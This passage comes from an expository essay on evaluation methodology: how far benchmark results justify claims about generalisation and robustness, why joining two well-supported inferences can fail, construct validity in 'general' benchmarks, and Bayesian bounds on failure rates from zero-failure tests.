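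Reynolds argues that adding domains does not solve this problem, because a longer list of successes does not supply a rule for which other tasks the model can do. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general ability, or it may depend on something all four tests share, such as short tasks, familiar formats or questions that include all the necessary information. Passing a fifth test with the same features would fit both explanations. A long task, or one where the model has to find the information itself, could distinguish between them.

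This doesn't conflict with the bound above, which falls with every hospital added, because those hospitals are sampled at random. If the model fails at some type of hospital, a random draw may include one, so repeated passes are evidence that such hospitals are rare. Tasks can't be sampled this way because nobody has a list of all of them, and testers tend to add tasks that resemble the ones they already have.

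Correlations between tests are better evidence of generalisation than the number of tests. If models that do well on one test also do well on eleven others, a twelfth success is less likely to be a coincidence. Reynolds cites a study of 591 language models on 12 tests that found a strong common factor in their scores. But such patterns can change. Reynolds also cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 92% of the variation between models from 2023–2024 and 64% after reasoning models arrived.

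### Joining two supported claims

People often reach a broad claim by joining narrower ones. Reynolds's main argument is that two well-supported inferences may not support the inference made by joining them:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁),

where Warr means that the evidence is sufficient and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making the first inference and then the second.

The two inferences together may not support a conclusion about the final work. In one of Reynolds's invented examples, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from a research tool. These results don't show that the reviewed memos will be sound, because neither study measured missing cases. If the tool misses an important case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations that are there, a fifth of the memos will be defective.

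Joining can fail even when both studies use the same systems and the same requests. Suppose that one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer faulty drafts, and another finds that reviewers catch 90% of faulty drafts overall. These invented figures are for 100 drafts from each of two systems:

| | Low-scoring system | High-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 45 | 5 |
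| Caught by reviewers | 44 | 1 |
| Faulty memos remaining | 1 | 4 |
| Prediction from the 90% average | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Both studies are right, since reviewers catch 45 of the 50 faulty drafts. But the low-scoring system makes up citations, which are easy to catch, while the high-scoring system leaves out cases, which is hard to notice. Joining the studies therefore picks the wrong system. If B is the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo, the correct calculation is

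P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) P(D = d | B).

The second study provides only P(Z | D), which is enough if the benchmark score gives no further information about the memo once the state of the draft is known.

In Taori and colleagues' results on photographs, robustness to brightness changes correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but training a model on brightness changes did not improve its effective robustness on that dataset.

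### "General" benchmarks

Benchmarks presented as tests of a general ability encourage the broadest claims. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) examines two of them, ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks meant to test language understanding. GLUE's makers collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and chose among them largely on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and about 1% from China. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". A score on either benchmark measures performance on those particular tasks or photographs, and the way they were chosen does not justify extending the result to all of language or vision.

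"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" compares general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world, and argues that adding more tasks would not help. It is right that no number of tasks would justify an unrestricted claim, such as Microsoft's statement in 2021 that an above-human score on SuperGLUE was "an important milestone toward general AI". But a new task can still show that an existing claim is wrong, as the motor data did for the training method MBCD.

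Raji and colleagues describe the problem as one of construct validity, which is how well a score measures the intended ability. External validity, or whether results hold in other settings, is a separate question, since a maths test could give the same results everywhere and still measure reading more than reasoning. Construct validity also matters for robustness, because OOD accuracy, effective robustness and worst-group accuracy can each rank a different model first. Anyone who claims that one model is "more robust" therefore has to say which of these they mean.

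In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers reviewed, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, 17% chose at least some test items at random, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These figures describe what the papers reported, so a benchmark may still be valid even if its paper gave no such evidence.

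Bean and colleagues consider the GSM8K problem set a generally valid test of school maths, but say that readers need more help with the broader claim that it tests logical reasoning. They also point out that exams taken without a calculator use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

The claim that a model is robust to every shift is false, because no model can be right both before and after every label flips. A claim of robustness can be tested only if it specifies the kind of shift, such as new hospitals or blurred images.

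### Whether these standards forbid induction

One objection to limiting claims to what someone has tested is that scientists could then never generalise, because nobody can test every hospital or task.

The standards above don't require that. Results from 59 randomly chosen hospitals can support a claim about thousands of others by ordinary induction. Van Calster and colleagues, despite their title, say that good results from tens of varied locations would be "important and reassuring", though they wouldn't guarantee good results at the next location. Reynolds also allows a claim to be broadened if there is evidence for each extension, and accepts less evidence for narrower or less risky uses.

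Background knowledge counts too. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, studied cases where no failures have occurred yet, and argue that analysts should use all the information they have instead of pretending to know nothing. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst starts with a "prior", a distribution that expresses what is already known about the failure rate p. A convenient choice is a prior proportional to (1 − p)^(b−1), where a larger b means more confidence that failures are rare. After k passes and no failures, the value that p is below with 95% probability is

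1 − 0.05^(1/(b + k)).

With b = 1, every failure rate is equally likely at first, and ten passes give a bound of 24%. If experience with similar models justifies b = 20, the same ten passes give a bound of 10%. Prior knowledge can also raise the bound. If the prior is centred on a 30% failure rate and carries about as much weight as results from ten earlier hospitals, ten passes give a bound of 30%, compared with 24% with no prior knowledge.

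The objection is therefore right that test results are not the only evidence. A developer with good reasons to expect similar results elsewhere should use those reasons, but has to state them, because the bound now depends on them as much as on the tests.

Developers could protect any claim by narrowing it until it fits the results. Reynolds acknowledges this risk and recommends writing down the claim, and what would count against it, before running the final test.

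### Rewriting a claim

Wang and colleagues' claim that MBCD consistently outperformed existing methods rested only on recognising actions, in three kitchens and with three kinds of actor. Even if a method won in three kitchens drawn at random, it could still lose in up to 63% of others, and these kitchens were not drawn at random. Together with Dong and colleagues' later tests, the results support a claim like this:

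With video and sound, MBCD was 5.1 points more accurate than ERM at recognising actions in unfamiliar kitchens, averaged over three kitchens. With transformer networks, the gain was only 0.7 points. MBCD did no better than ERM at diagnosing motor faults or predicting sentiment. These results are a reason to try MBCD on video from another kitchen, but not to expect it to help with other tasks.
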